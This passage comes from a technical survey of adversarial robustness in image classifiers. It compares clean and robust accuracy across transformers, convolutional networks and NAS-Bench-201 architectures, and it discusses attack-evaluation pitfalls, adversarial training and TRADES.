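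A model's robust-accuracy curve starts at its clean accuracy, since an attacker with a budget of zero can change nothing, and it never rises as the budget grows. If one model has higher clean accuracy than another but lower robust accuracy at some budget, their curves must have crossed at a smaller budget. Kendall's τ between clean accuracy and robust accuracy at budget ε reflects how many pairs of models have swapped places. It is 1 at ε = 0, and each swapped pair lowers it by 2 divided by the total number of pairs.

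The area under a model's curve of accuracy against perturbation size equals its mean minimum distortion, provided that images it misclassifies without any perturbation count as zero. Each of N images adds a strip of height 1/N that runs from zero to that image's minimum distortion, and the areas of the strips add up to the mean. Two models can therefore have the same mean distortion, the measure Linsley and colleagues used for their 283 networks, while one is more accurate at small perturbations and the other at large ones.

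*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* illustrates this with toy data.

In that 2020 paper, one classifier fails on half the points at a perturbation budget of ε, and the other fails on none. At 2ε the first still fails on half, but the second fails on all, so the choice of budget determines which classifier ranks as more robust.

Real models do the same. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained two copies of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on equal parts clean and adversarial pictures. The adversarial pictures had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255 for one copy and 16/255 for the other, and the first copy also had a richer training recipe. The researchers then ran a set of attacks at three sizes, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 and ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets that grow in the same proportion. A picture survives only if every attack fails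 on it. Multiplying the published survival shares by clean accuracy gives points on each model's curve:

| Attack size (ℓ∞ part) | Trained at 0.5/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 74.7% | 70.0% |
| 0.5/255 | 56.6% | 36.2% |
| 2/255 | 13.4% | 15.6% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The first copy leads by 20 points at the smallest attack size and trails at the two larger sizes, so the curves cross between 0.5/255 and 2/255.

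Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal between two ResNet-152 networks, one trained against perturbations of 4/255 and the other against larger ones. The first had higher clean accuracy (72.4% versus 67.0%) and higher accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 (46.7% versus 41.0%). At 8/255, the second was more accurate under attack, so clean accuracy predicted the more robust network only at the smaller perturbation size.

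### Transformers and convolutional networks

The longest-running dispute over perturbation budgets concerns two families of image classifier. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond only to local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them in each layer. Linsley and colleagues found transformers more tolerant of perturbations, but earlier studies had disagreed.

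Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found no advantage for transformers. They attacked eight models on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ = 0.031 (about 8/255) and seven on ImageNet at 0.062 (about 16/255), using 1,000 correctly labelled pictures for each attack. The ImageNet models were three vision transformers (ViT), two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer models (BiT), which are large ResNets pretrained on more data. The last two columns below give the share of those pictures that each model still labelled correctly under FGSM and APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

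| ImageNet model | Clean accuracy | Correct after FGSM | Correct after APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 (512-pixel input) | 85.4% | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 85.3% | 60.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16 (224-pixel input) | 82.0% | 27.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B-16 | 80.3% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 79.9% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% |

The rank correlation between clean accuracy and survival under FGSM is ρ = 0.86. Higher clean accuracy does not directly raise the survival scores, because the attack starts only from correctly labelled pictures. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore suggest that more accurate models are much more robust. Under APGD, however, survival falls to zero for all of these models and for the eight CIFAR-10 models, so there is no ranking left at these perturbation budgets. Some models might still be more robust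 than others at smaller budgets.

Tang and colleagues tested smaller perturbations and found that transformers were more robust. They trained 49 hand-designed architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with the same basic image augmentation. At the smallest perturbation size, ViT-B/16 kept 22.3% of its correct answers against the worst of all the attacks, while WideResNet-101-2, a convolutional network, kept 9.6%. The five most robust architectures under AutoAttack were all transformers.

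Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the different budgets, and the figures from Tang and colleagues support this explanation. The 22.3% for ViT-B/16 falls to 0.06% at the middle ℓ∞ budget and to zero at the largest. On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues used a budget twice that largest one and about 32 times the smallest, so any advantage for transformers would have disappeared well below that budget.

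The order can also change before every model's accuracy under attack falls to zero. Under PGD, Tang and colleagues found that DeiT, a family of transformers, was more robust than the convolutional ResNeXt family at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. PGD can miss adversarial examples that a combination of attacks finds, so part of this reversal may come from the choice of attack.

The two studies also differ in how they trained their models. Tang and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements partly to training, because researchers often gave transformers heavy image augmentation that they did not give convolutional networks. Using one recipe for all models removes that advantage but leaves the transformers poorly trained. Their ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy, against 76.3% for their ResNet-50 and 80.3% for the pretrained ViT-B-16 in the table above. A recipe designed for transformers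 raised their ViT's clean accuracy to 75.1%, but the share of its correct answers that stayed correct under the smallest attacks fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. Robust accuracy, the product of these two figures, went from 14.8% to 14.0%, so the higher clean accuracy brought no gain under attack.

"Transformer" is also too broad a category to settle the question. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, behaved more like a convolutional network in the RobustART tests. ARES-Bench also found a difference among standard-trained models: the plain ViT resisted large perturbations best, while Swin-B lost accuracy quickly. Among adversarially trained models in ARES-Bench, the best transformer had 62.3% robust accuracy at 4/255 and the best convolutional network had 60.1%. Sampling noise could account for much of that gap, since the test used 1,000 images.

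### Clean accuracy, pretraining and model size

Neither benchmark reports a rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness, but in both, the models with the highest clean accuracy were not the most robust. In RobustART, the five architectures with the highest clean accuracy were ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, RegNetX-6400M, ResNet-152 and Swin-B. None of them was among the five most robust to AutoAttack, which were two versions of ViT, two of ViTAE (a transformer with some convolutional features) and DeiT-B.

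Models with nearly equal clean accuracy can also differ widely in robustness. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, another convolutional network, have almost the same clean accuracy and number of parameters. Under PGD at 0.5/255, WideResNet-101-2 kept 36.6% of its correct answers and RepVGG-B3 kept 23.7%.

The ARES-Bench curves show a similar pattern among standard-trained models. As the perturbation budget grew, Swin-B, XCiT-L and T2T-24, three transformers with clean accuracies of 82% to 83%, lost accuracy faster than several less accurate models, including ViT-L (75.2%). Liu and colleagues infer that the decision boundaries of these three transformers lie closer to the input images.

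The models in these comparisons differ in architecture as well as accuracy. ARES-Bench also includes models that share an architecture but differ in pretraining, so comparing them holds architecture fixed. Two of the pretraining methods below are self-supervised, meaning the model first learns from unlabelled pictures. MAE trains it to fill in hidden patches, and MoCo v3 trains it to recognise altered versions of the same picture.

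| Architecture | Pretraining added | Clean accuracy | Robustness under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 75.2% → 85.8% | Higher |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 84.3% → 86.6% | Higher |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21k | 83.4% → 85.1% | Lower |
| ViT-L | MAE | 75.2% → 85.1% | Lower, mainly at large budgets |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3 | 75.9% → 74.6% | Higher |

Accuracy and robustness moved in the same direction in two of the five cases. The two ViT-L rows are the most informative because both kinds of pretraining added about ten points of clean accuracy to the same design, but one raised robustness and the other lowered it. The MAE result is less certain than the rest because the paper's main text reports a loss and its appendix reports a gain. The pretrained ViT-L was the most robust of the models without adversarial training, so high accuracy does not rule out relatively high robustness.

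Tang and colleagues found instead that pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduced worst-case robustness for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They counted a model as failing on an image if any attack succeeded under any of three norms, whereas the ARES-Bench curves use AutoAttack under ℓ∞ alone. This difference could explain why the two studies disagree about ViT, but neither group tested it. Hesse and colleagues, who used a different set of transformers, also found a small average loss of robustness.

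Model size had a more regular effect in RobustART. Within most families, larger models were both more accurate and more robust, as Su and colleagues had found for deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks. Clean accuracy can therefore predict the robustness ranking within a family even when it fails to do so across families. Small networks designed for phones, such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, did not follow this pattern consistently. In ARES-Bench, however, the curves of standard-trained models from the same family lie so close together that model size hardly matters.

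The choice of norm can reverse how models rank, as it did for EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks. From the smallest version tested to the largest, robustness to PGD fell under ℓ∞ but rose under ℓ1 and ℓ2. This is probably because larger EfficientNets take larger images, from 224 pixels wide for B0 to 260 for B2. A larger image gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change by ε, but it spreads an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget over more values.

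Tang and colleagues used three supernets to separate the effect of network size from that of input image width. A supernet is a large network trained so that smaller networks cut from it work without retraining. They sampled 600 of these smaller networks at random and another 600 in which only one property varied at a time. Bigger networks were more robust in the two ResNet supernets but not reliably in the MobileNet one. In all three, larger input images lowered adversarial robustness and more layers in the final stage raised it. The 1,200 results are far from independent because networks cut from the same supernet share weights.

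### Attacks that fail unnoticed

Attack strength can reorder models even at a fixed perturbation budget. In ARES-Bench at 4/255, the ResNet-152 trained against larger perturbations had 48.8% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 46.5% for an adversarially trained ResNet-101. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-101 was ahead by 42.2% to 41.0%. That gap is only 12 images out of 1,000, but accuracy fell 7.8 points from PGD to AutoAttack for the ResNet-152 and only 4.3 for the ResNet-101, so PGD had overestimated the ResNet-152's robustness by more.

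One-step attacks can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues found that the Big Transfer model BiT-M-R101x3 kept 85.2% of its correct answers under the one-step attack FGSM, the best result of the eight models, but none under the multi-step attack PGD.

An iterated attack can also stop too early. PGD with T steps of size α can move a pixel value at most T·α from its starting point. If T·α is smaller than ε and the attack starts at the original image, no pixel value can change by the full ε. Even when T·α equals ε, a value changes by ε only if every step moves it in the same direction.

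More steps do not help if the gradient is exactly zero. Croce and Hein had shown that this can happen in a published defence, and Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found it in undefended classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. A linear classifier, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-20 all labelled more than 99.9% of clean bubbles correctly. They ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. The first gradient was zero for all 1,000 images on the ResNet-20, for the 500 filled bubbles on the small network, and for none on the linear classifier.

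The cause is the rounding problem that Croce and Hein described. With two classes, the point at which it begins is easy to calculate. Let z₁ be the raw score for the correct class and z₂ the score for the other. The model turns these into a probability for the wrong class:

q = e^z₂ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

The slope of the cross-entropy loss is −q with respect to z₁ and q with respect to z₂, and every pixel's gradient is a weighted sum of these two slopes. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so once the scores are more than about 103 apart, the computer stores q as zero and every pixel's gradient is zero too. For empty bubbles on the small network, q averaged about 10⁻²¹, which is still large enough to give PGD a direction.

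A ranking based on PGD would put the ResNet-20 above the linear classifier here for a reason unrelated to how far away the adversarial examples are. If the most accurate models in a comparison are also the most confident, the same error could make clean accuracy look like a good predictor of robustness. Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by attacking the difference between the raw scores, whose slopes do not shrink as confidence grows. They had to change AutoAttack's DLR loss to do this, because it uses the third-highest score and so cannot work with only two classes.

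### Warning signs and checks

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for results that a working attack should not produce, such as an iterated attack doing worse than a one-step attack. In ARES-Bench, an adversarially trained XCiT-L has 55.7% accuracy under one-step FGSM but 57.1% under 100-step PGD. This may be a misprint, since accuracy is 2 to 8 points lower under PGD than under FGSM for the other 18 models in the table. If it isn't, PGD failed on this model, and AutoAttack's 49.6% is the figure to use.

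Raising the perturbation budget should never reduce an attack's success rate, because every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. On the ballot pictures, however, APGD's success rate against a VGG-16 network fell at a larger budget. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, because it can turn the picture into one from another class. The three convolutional networks in the ballot study still appeared partly robust to unlimited perturbations, which showed that the attacks had failed.

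To test whether an attack has run long enough, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although attacks on some models have needed a million.

Researchers can check for gradient masking with attacks that do not use the model's gradients, such as random noise, searches that use only the model's outputs, and transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a similar model and try them on the target. These attacks should usually do worse than a white-box attack, so if they succeed on many pictures where it fails, the gradients are probably misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper, still lists masked gradients, too few steps, poor step sizes and unsuitable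 losses among the common causes of overestimated robustness.

When several attacks are available, Carlini and colleagues advise counting a model as correct on an image only if it withstands all of them, as AutoAttack and RobustART's worst-case scores do. Otherwise a study may find one model better under a weak attack and another better under a strong one, and give both results equal weight.

Records of how an attack progresses are less useful for ranking models. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, once on clean data and twice with adversarial training at different budgets, and then followed 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly labelled pictures per model. The two adversarially trained models had substantially different robust accuracy, but their losses rose similarly and their gradients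 were about equally steady from step to step. The number of steps before the label changed separated the models more clearly. A loss that has levelled off may therefore indicate that PGD has finished searching, but it is weak evidence of which model is more robust.

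## Thousands of architectures trained under one recipe

The models in a survey usually differ in architecture, training data and training recipe, so it is hard to tell which of these produced a correlation between accuracy and robustness. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) avoided this problem by attacking 6,466 small networks that differ in architecture but share one training recipe. *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) then retrained the same architectures with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy predicts accuracy under PGD poorly among the standard-trained networks but almost perfectly among the adversarially trained ones.

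### The NAS-Bench-201 networks

Both studies use NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark for neural architecture search (NAS), which automates network design. Every network in it repeats one small building block, a cell, inside the same outer structure. A cell has four nodes, which hold intermediate results, connected by six edges. Each edge applies one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, 3×3 average pooling (which blurs its input), skip (which copies its input unchanged) or zero (which removes the edge).

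Each cell has six edges with five options per edge, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Skip and zero edges can make differently written cells equivalent, so only 6,466 of these are distinct. The benchmark provides each distinct cell trained separately for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels), for a total of 19,398 trained networks.

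Networks trained under the same recipe still differ in size, since a cell full of 3×3 convolutions has far more parameters than one full of skips. Jung and colleagues found that larger networks were generally more robust, but robustness also varied widely among networks of the same size. The 408 networks whose only convolutions are two 3×3 ones have the same number of parameters and differ only in how the operations are arranged, yet their average accuracy over all attacks and budgets on CIFAR-10 ranged from 21% to 40%.

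The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 40 steps, the self-tuning APGD with 100 steps, and Square Attack with 5,000 search steps. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

### The low correlation under PGD

Wu and colleagues calculated rank correlations for both sets of networks on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | ρ, clean and FGSM accuracy | ρ, clean and PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.891 | 0.322 |
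| Adversarial | 0.989 | 0.985 |

Among networks with standard training, clean accuracy predicts accuracy under FGSM well but accuracy under PGD much less well, so testing with FGSM alone would overstate the link between clean accuracy and robustness. FGSM accuracy is also a poor guide to PGD accuracy in these networks (ρ = 0.487).

The 0.322 figure could be a floor effect, because 8/255 is a large perturbation for a network with no defence. One network in the released data has 85.6% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under PGD falls to 58.2% at 0.5/255, 29.5% at 1/255, 3.4% at 2/255, 0.2% at 3/255, and 0.0% at both 4/255 and 8/255.

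A short calculation gives the number of networks that would have to be at the floor. Suppose that robust accuracy would otherwise follow clean accuracy perfectly, but that the attack reduces the least accurate share t of the networks to exactly zero. Their ranks are then tied, and

ρ = √(1 − t³)

If half the networks are tied, ρ is still 0.94. It falls to 0.322 only when the tied share, t, reaches 96%. Networks near the floor may instead each classify a few attacked images correctly, which puts them in a more or less random order. In that case ρ = 1 − t³, where t is the share of networks near the floor, and ρ falls to 0.322 when t is 88%.

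So the floor could account for the whole drop only if about nine in ten networks were at it. That is plausible at 8/255, though neither paper reports the share. A better test would use budgets small enough to leave most networks well above zero.

Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, provide indirect evidence at 1/255. A zero-cost proxy is a number computed from an untrained network that helps to predict its accuracy after training. Lukasik et al. fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the networks, using 15 proxies as inputs. The table shows its R² on the remaining 20%, where 1 is perfect prediction and a negative value means worse predictions than always guessing the average. The last two columns use only one proxy, the same one for clean and PGD accuracy within each dataset.

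| Dataset | Clean, 15 proxies | PGD, 15 proxies | Clean, one proxy | PGD, one proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.84 | −0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, one proxy predicts clean accuracy well but does not predict PGD accuracy at 1/255. If the two accuracies were closely tied, a proxy that predicted one should largely predict the other. They therefore seem only loosely related, even at a perturbation size where networks still classify a good share of images correctly. This is weaker evidence than a rank correlation would be, because the proxy's R² depends heavily on the few networks with extreme values.

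### Choosing a network at 1/255

Jung and colleagues also ran search algorithms on CIFAR-10, once guided by clean accuracy and once by FGSM accuracy at 1/255, and compared the results at that budget.

| Search guided by | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | APGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 18.74% |
| FGSM accuracy | 93.86% | 69.10% | 23.18% |

Giving up 0.8 points of clean accuracy raises accuracy by 5.2 points under FGSM and 4.4 under APGD. The gain comes from more correct answers surviving the attack, with the share that survive APGD rising from 19.8% to 24.7%. Someone who picked the network with the highest clean accuracy would miss this modest improvement.

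The highest APGD accuracy of any network in the space is 54.02%, about 35 points more than the search by clean accuracy achieved. The paper neither identifies this network nor gives its clean accuracy, so it is unclear whether those 35 points could be gained without losing accuracy on clean images.

The score implies only that the network's clean accuracy is at least 54%. If its clean accuracy is 60%, it gives more correct answers overall than the 94.65% network only when an attacker alters more than about 50% of the pictures. If its clean accuracy is 85%, that threshold drops to 21%. A user who expects few attacks might reasonably reject the network in either case. The released data list clean and APGD accuracy for every architecture, so anyone can look up the network's actual clean accuracy.

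The 54.02% may also be too high. Jung and colleagues ran APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which is prone to vanishing gradients. The highest of 6,466 scores is more likely than a typical one to come from a network on which the attack failed. The Square Attack result for the same network would be a useful check.

On CIFAR-10, the network with the highest clean accuracy and the one with the highest average accuracy under attack differ in at most three of the six operations in their cells. Changing a single operation in the most accurate network can make it more robust while slightly lowering its clean accuracy. In one case, replacing a 3×3 convolution with average pooling increases robustness and reduces the number of parameters.

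### The same architectures after adversarial training

Wu and colleagues trained each architecture for 50 epochs on adversarial examples from seven-step PGD at 8/255. They used three random seeds on each of the three datasets, for a total of about 58,000 networks and 107,000 GPU hours. They tested the networks with FGSM, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. The correlation of 0.985 is for PGD.

The paper's appendix lists CIFAR-10 results for five of the networks, and these results help explain why the correlation is so high. Each network is the most robust of those with a given number of zero edges. The surviving share is PGD accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

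| Zero edges | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, 8/255 | Surviving share, 8/255 | PGD accuracy, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.46% | 48.26% | 60.7% | 0.83% |
| 1 | 79.28% | 47.98% | 60.5% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 78.42% | 47.11% | 60.1% | 0.80% |
| 3 | 74.56% | 44.42% | 59.6% | 0.79% |
| 4 | 53.20% | 31.91% | 60.0% | 1.93% |

Clean accuracy varies by 26 points across the networks, but the share of each network's correct answers that survives PGD at 8/255 stays within about one point of 60%. Networks with high clean accuracy are therefore no less fragile than the others, and the ranking under attack matches the clean ranking only because they start with more correct answers.

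Five networks, each the best of its group, cannot establish that this pattern holds for all 6,466. If it does, a correlation of 0.985 is what the identity relating clean and robust accuracy would produce when the attack success rate is almost constant. The correlation between clean accuracy and attack success rate would settle whether the pattern is general.

The last column shows a floor effect in the same five networks. The rank correlation between clean and PGD accuracy is 1 at 8/255 and −0.3 at 32/255. At 32/255, the four networks with the highest clean accuracy each classify only 77 to 83 of 10,000 pictures correctly, too close together to rank, and the network with the lowest clean accuracy has the highest PGD accuracy. Adversarial training thus keeps accuracy high enough to rank the networks at 8/255, but not at four times that budget. This makes it more likely that a floor effect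 accounts for much of the low correlation of 0.322 among the standard-trained networks.

Results on ordinary image damage are similar. Wu and colleagues tested the adversarially trained networks on 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and snow, at the highest severity. For 12 of them, the correlation between accuracy on the damaged images and PGD accuracy at 3/255 is at least 0.98, so networks that do well on one test tend to do well on nearly all. The largest exception is reduced contrast, with a correlation of −0.56. The networks fail on it at that severity, much as they do when an attack is too strong.

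PGD accuracy after adversarial training correlates at 0.970 with clean accuracy after standard training, but at only 0.382 with PGD accuracy after standard training. Ranking standard-trained models by clean accuracy is therefore a much better way to choose an architecture for adversarial training than ranking them by PGD accuracy at 8/255. The ten architectures with the highest average robust accuracy also differ markedly between standard and adversarial training.

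### Range restriction among the top networks

Clean accuracy may not identify the best network, despite a correlation of 0.985 over the whole search space. Wu and colleagues observed that the clean and robust rankings agree closely among the weaker networks but less well near the top. This happens because small differences in fragility are enough to change the robust ranking of networks with nearly the same clean accuracy, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

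The networks chosen by various search methods are a convenient example. NASI and KNAS rate architectures without training them. DARTS and AdvRush train one large network that contains all the options and then cut it down. Local search repeatedly looks for a better network among those that differ from the current one by one operation. The figures for random and local search are averages over 100 runs.

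| Selection method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 33.2% | 21.3% |
| AdvRush | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| NASI | 66.6% | 37.9% |
| KNAS | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Random search by clean accuracy | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| Highest average robust accuracy in the space | 79.4% | 48.2% |
| Local search by clean accuracy | 79.6% | 47.8% |

The rank correlation across all seven rows is 0.93. Only two pairs of neighbours are out of order, and both are in the last four rows. KNAS is swapped with random search, and local search with the most robust network. The correlation falls to 0.6 for the last four rows alone and to −1 for the last two, because removing the weaker networks leaves only the close comparisons.

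A standard formula gives the size of the effect for an ordinary correlation r, if the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it. Let u be the standard deviation of clean accuracy among the selected networks, divided by its value among all of them. The correlation within the selection is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.985 across the whole set, the correlation is about 0.50 in a group whose clean accuracies vary a tenth as much, and 0.27 in one where they vary a twentieth as much. The correlation can therefore be nearly perfect across thousands of architectures but weak among the few that a developer would seriously consider.

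Choosing the wrong one of these networks reduces robustness only slightly, though. Local search by clean accuracy finds a network with PGD accuracy 0.4 points below that of the most robust network. Local search by PGD accuracy reaches 48.1%, 0.3 points higher than the search by clean accuracy. On 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 48% is 0.5 points. Comparing networks on the same images is more precise than that, but a new test set could still change the order of the top networks.

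Ignoring clean accuracy can lower robust accuracy by much more. AdvRush is designed to find robust architectures, yet the one it selects is 14 points less accurate under PGD than the average result of random search by clean accuracy. In this search space, with adversarial training, clean accuracy works well for discarding poor architectures but doesn't reliably rank the best ones.

### Agreement between the three datasets

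Jung and colleagues compared how the standard-trained networks rank on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120. The rankings correlate positively across datasets under FGSM, but under the stronger attacks Kendall's τ between datasets is close to zero or negative. An architecture that withstands PGD relatively well on CIFAR-10 may therefore do no better than average on CIFAR-100.

Floor effects could explain the values near zero, since a meaningless order on one dataset would not match the order on another. They explain the clearly negative values less easily. With 6,466 networks in random order, chance would rarely move τ more than about 0.02 from zero, so something systematic must favour different architectures on different datasets.

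Image size is one possible explanation. An ImageNet16-120 image has only a quarter as many values for an ℓ∞ attacker to change as a CIFAR image, so the same budget could be overwhelming on one dataset and moderate on the other. Nobody has tested this on these networks.

Lukasik and colleagues' results at 1/255 also differ by dataset. On ImageNet16-120, a single proxy predicts clean and PGD accuracy about equally well (R² of 0.61 and 0.58), but on CIFAR-10 it predicts only clean accuracy. Clean and robust accuracy may therefore be more closely related on ImageNet16-120. R² does not show the direction of that relation, so accurate networks there could be either more or less robust.

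Wu and colleagues ranked the adversarially trained architectures by average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found that the order largely held on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120. They suggest searching for a robust architecture on a small dataset and using it on a larger one. Their correlations of 0.985 and 0.322 between clean and PGD accuracy are for CIFAR-10 only.

All three datasets contain tiny photographs, and two have images of the same size. Agreement among them is an easier test than agreement between, say, small photographs and medical scans, which a later section covers.

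### Limits of one search space, and later work

The 6,466 networks are small by current standards. The most robust one after adversarial training has 79.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the defended models in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 82% to 94%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the search space contains only convolutional networks and no transformers. The networks also share an outer structure and often differ by a single operation, so they provide much less independent evidence than 6,466 unrelated networks would.

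*On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu et al., 2020) had earlier compared more varied designs, testing networks found by automated search against hand-designed ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of flower photographs, all without adversarial training. The automatically designed networks generally had the best clean accuracy, and on the two CIFAR datasets they were also clearly more robust to FGSM, a one-step attack. Under PGD, which takes many steps, the hand-designed networks were more robust on every dataset. A ranking that holds among similar cells may therefore fail between networks designed by different methods, and the result again depended on whether the attack had one step or many.

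NAS-Bench-201 has remained the usual benchmark. *HERCULES* (2026), which reviews earlier work on searching for robust architectures, describes its adversarially trained version as a common framework for future evaluations. Some researchers have started to search outside it. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) let an evolutionary algorithm change the layers and connections of convolutional networks freely, without a fixed cell. They trained each candidate only on clean CIFAR-10 images, so that any robustness would come from its architecture.

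The algorithm scored each candidate on a combination of clean accuracy and the share of correct answers that stayed correct under FGSM. Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM partly because they expected stronger attacks to reduce nearly every candidate's accuracy under attack to zero, leaving no differences in robustness to select on. They also had to screen out networks that looked robust only because they gave almost every image the same label.

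The best network had 87% clean accuracy and 33% accuracy against FGSM. Longer standard training raised these to 93% and 47%, so accuracy and measured robustness improved together within one architecture. But clean accuracy and robustness also agreed closely under FGSM among the NAS-Bench-201 networks, and that agreement mostly disappeared under PGD. After adversarial training, the evolved network reached about 40% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 27% to 64% for the defended models in *VanillaBench*.

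## Models trained against attacks

Adversarial training makes a network more robust and usually less accurate on clean images. Comparisons that mix defended and undefended models therefore tend to show robustness falling as clean accuracy rises. Among defended models alone, those with higher clean accuracy are usually also more robust.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Standard training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for parameters that still give a low average loss after an attacker has changed every picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

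min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum is the attack, in which PGD searches for a harmful δ for each batch of pictures. An ordinary training step, the outer minimum, then lowers the loss on the changed pictures. Each batch needs a new attack because the updated network has different weak points. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to standard training.

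In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained several architectures this way at up to nine ℓ2 budgets ε, using three PGD steps of size 2ε/3 per image. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy for three of these architectures.

| Training budget (ℓ2) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.79% | 75.80% | 77.91% |
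| 0.25 | 67.43% | 74.14% | 77.10% |
| 1 | 62.32% | 70.43% | 75.51% |
| 3 | 53.12% | 62.83% | 69.67% |
| 5 | 45.59% | 56.13% | 65.20% |

A toy example from the same paper suggests why larger budgets reduce accuracy. Suppose that the brightness of a single pixel decides the label and differs between the two classes by less than ε. A standard network can separate the classes perfectly, but one trained to ignore every change of size ε cannot use that pixel. Real images presumably contain many such weak but useful cues.

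Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more in some networks than in others. ResNet-18 loses 24 points from the smallest perturbation budget to the largest, while the much wider Wide ResNet-50-4 loses 13. Even so, the ranking of architectures by clean accuracy barely changes. Salman and colleagues list ten architectures under both standard training and training at ε = 3, and the two rankings correlate at ρ = 0.96.

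TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), has an explicit setting for the trade-off. Its loss for one picture is

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for picture x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The right-hand term penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the answer was correct. The two terms correspond to the two ways of failing:

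1 − robust accuracy = (1 − clean accuracy) + clean accuracy × ASR

Raising β puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy. If β were very large, the best solution would be a useless network that gives every picture the same probabilities.

RobustBench lists two WideResNet-34-10 models for CIFAR-10, one trained with PGD and one with TRADES. The PGD model has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the TRADES model has 84.92% and 53.08%. The TRADES model is about two points less accurate on clean images but nine points more accurate under attack, although differences in the training schedule may account for part of the gain.

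### The same clean accuracy with and without a defence

At a small training budget, adversarial training can transform a network's robustness while leaving its clean accuracy where it was. Klabunde and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet100 at five ℓ2 budgets:

| Training budget | Test budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 0.25 | 79.00% | 45.92% | 58.1% |
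| 0.25 | 0.25 | 79.28% | 73.60% | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.16% | 68.44% | 88.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 74.30% | 60.86% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 69.88% | 47.54% | 68.0% |

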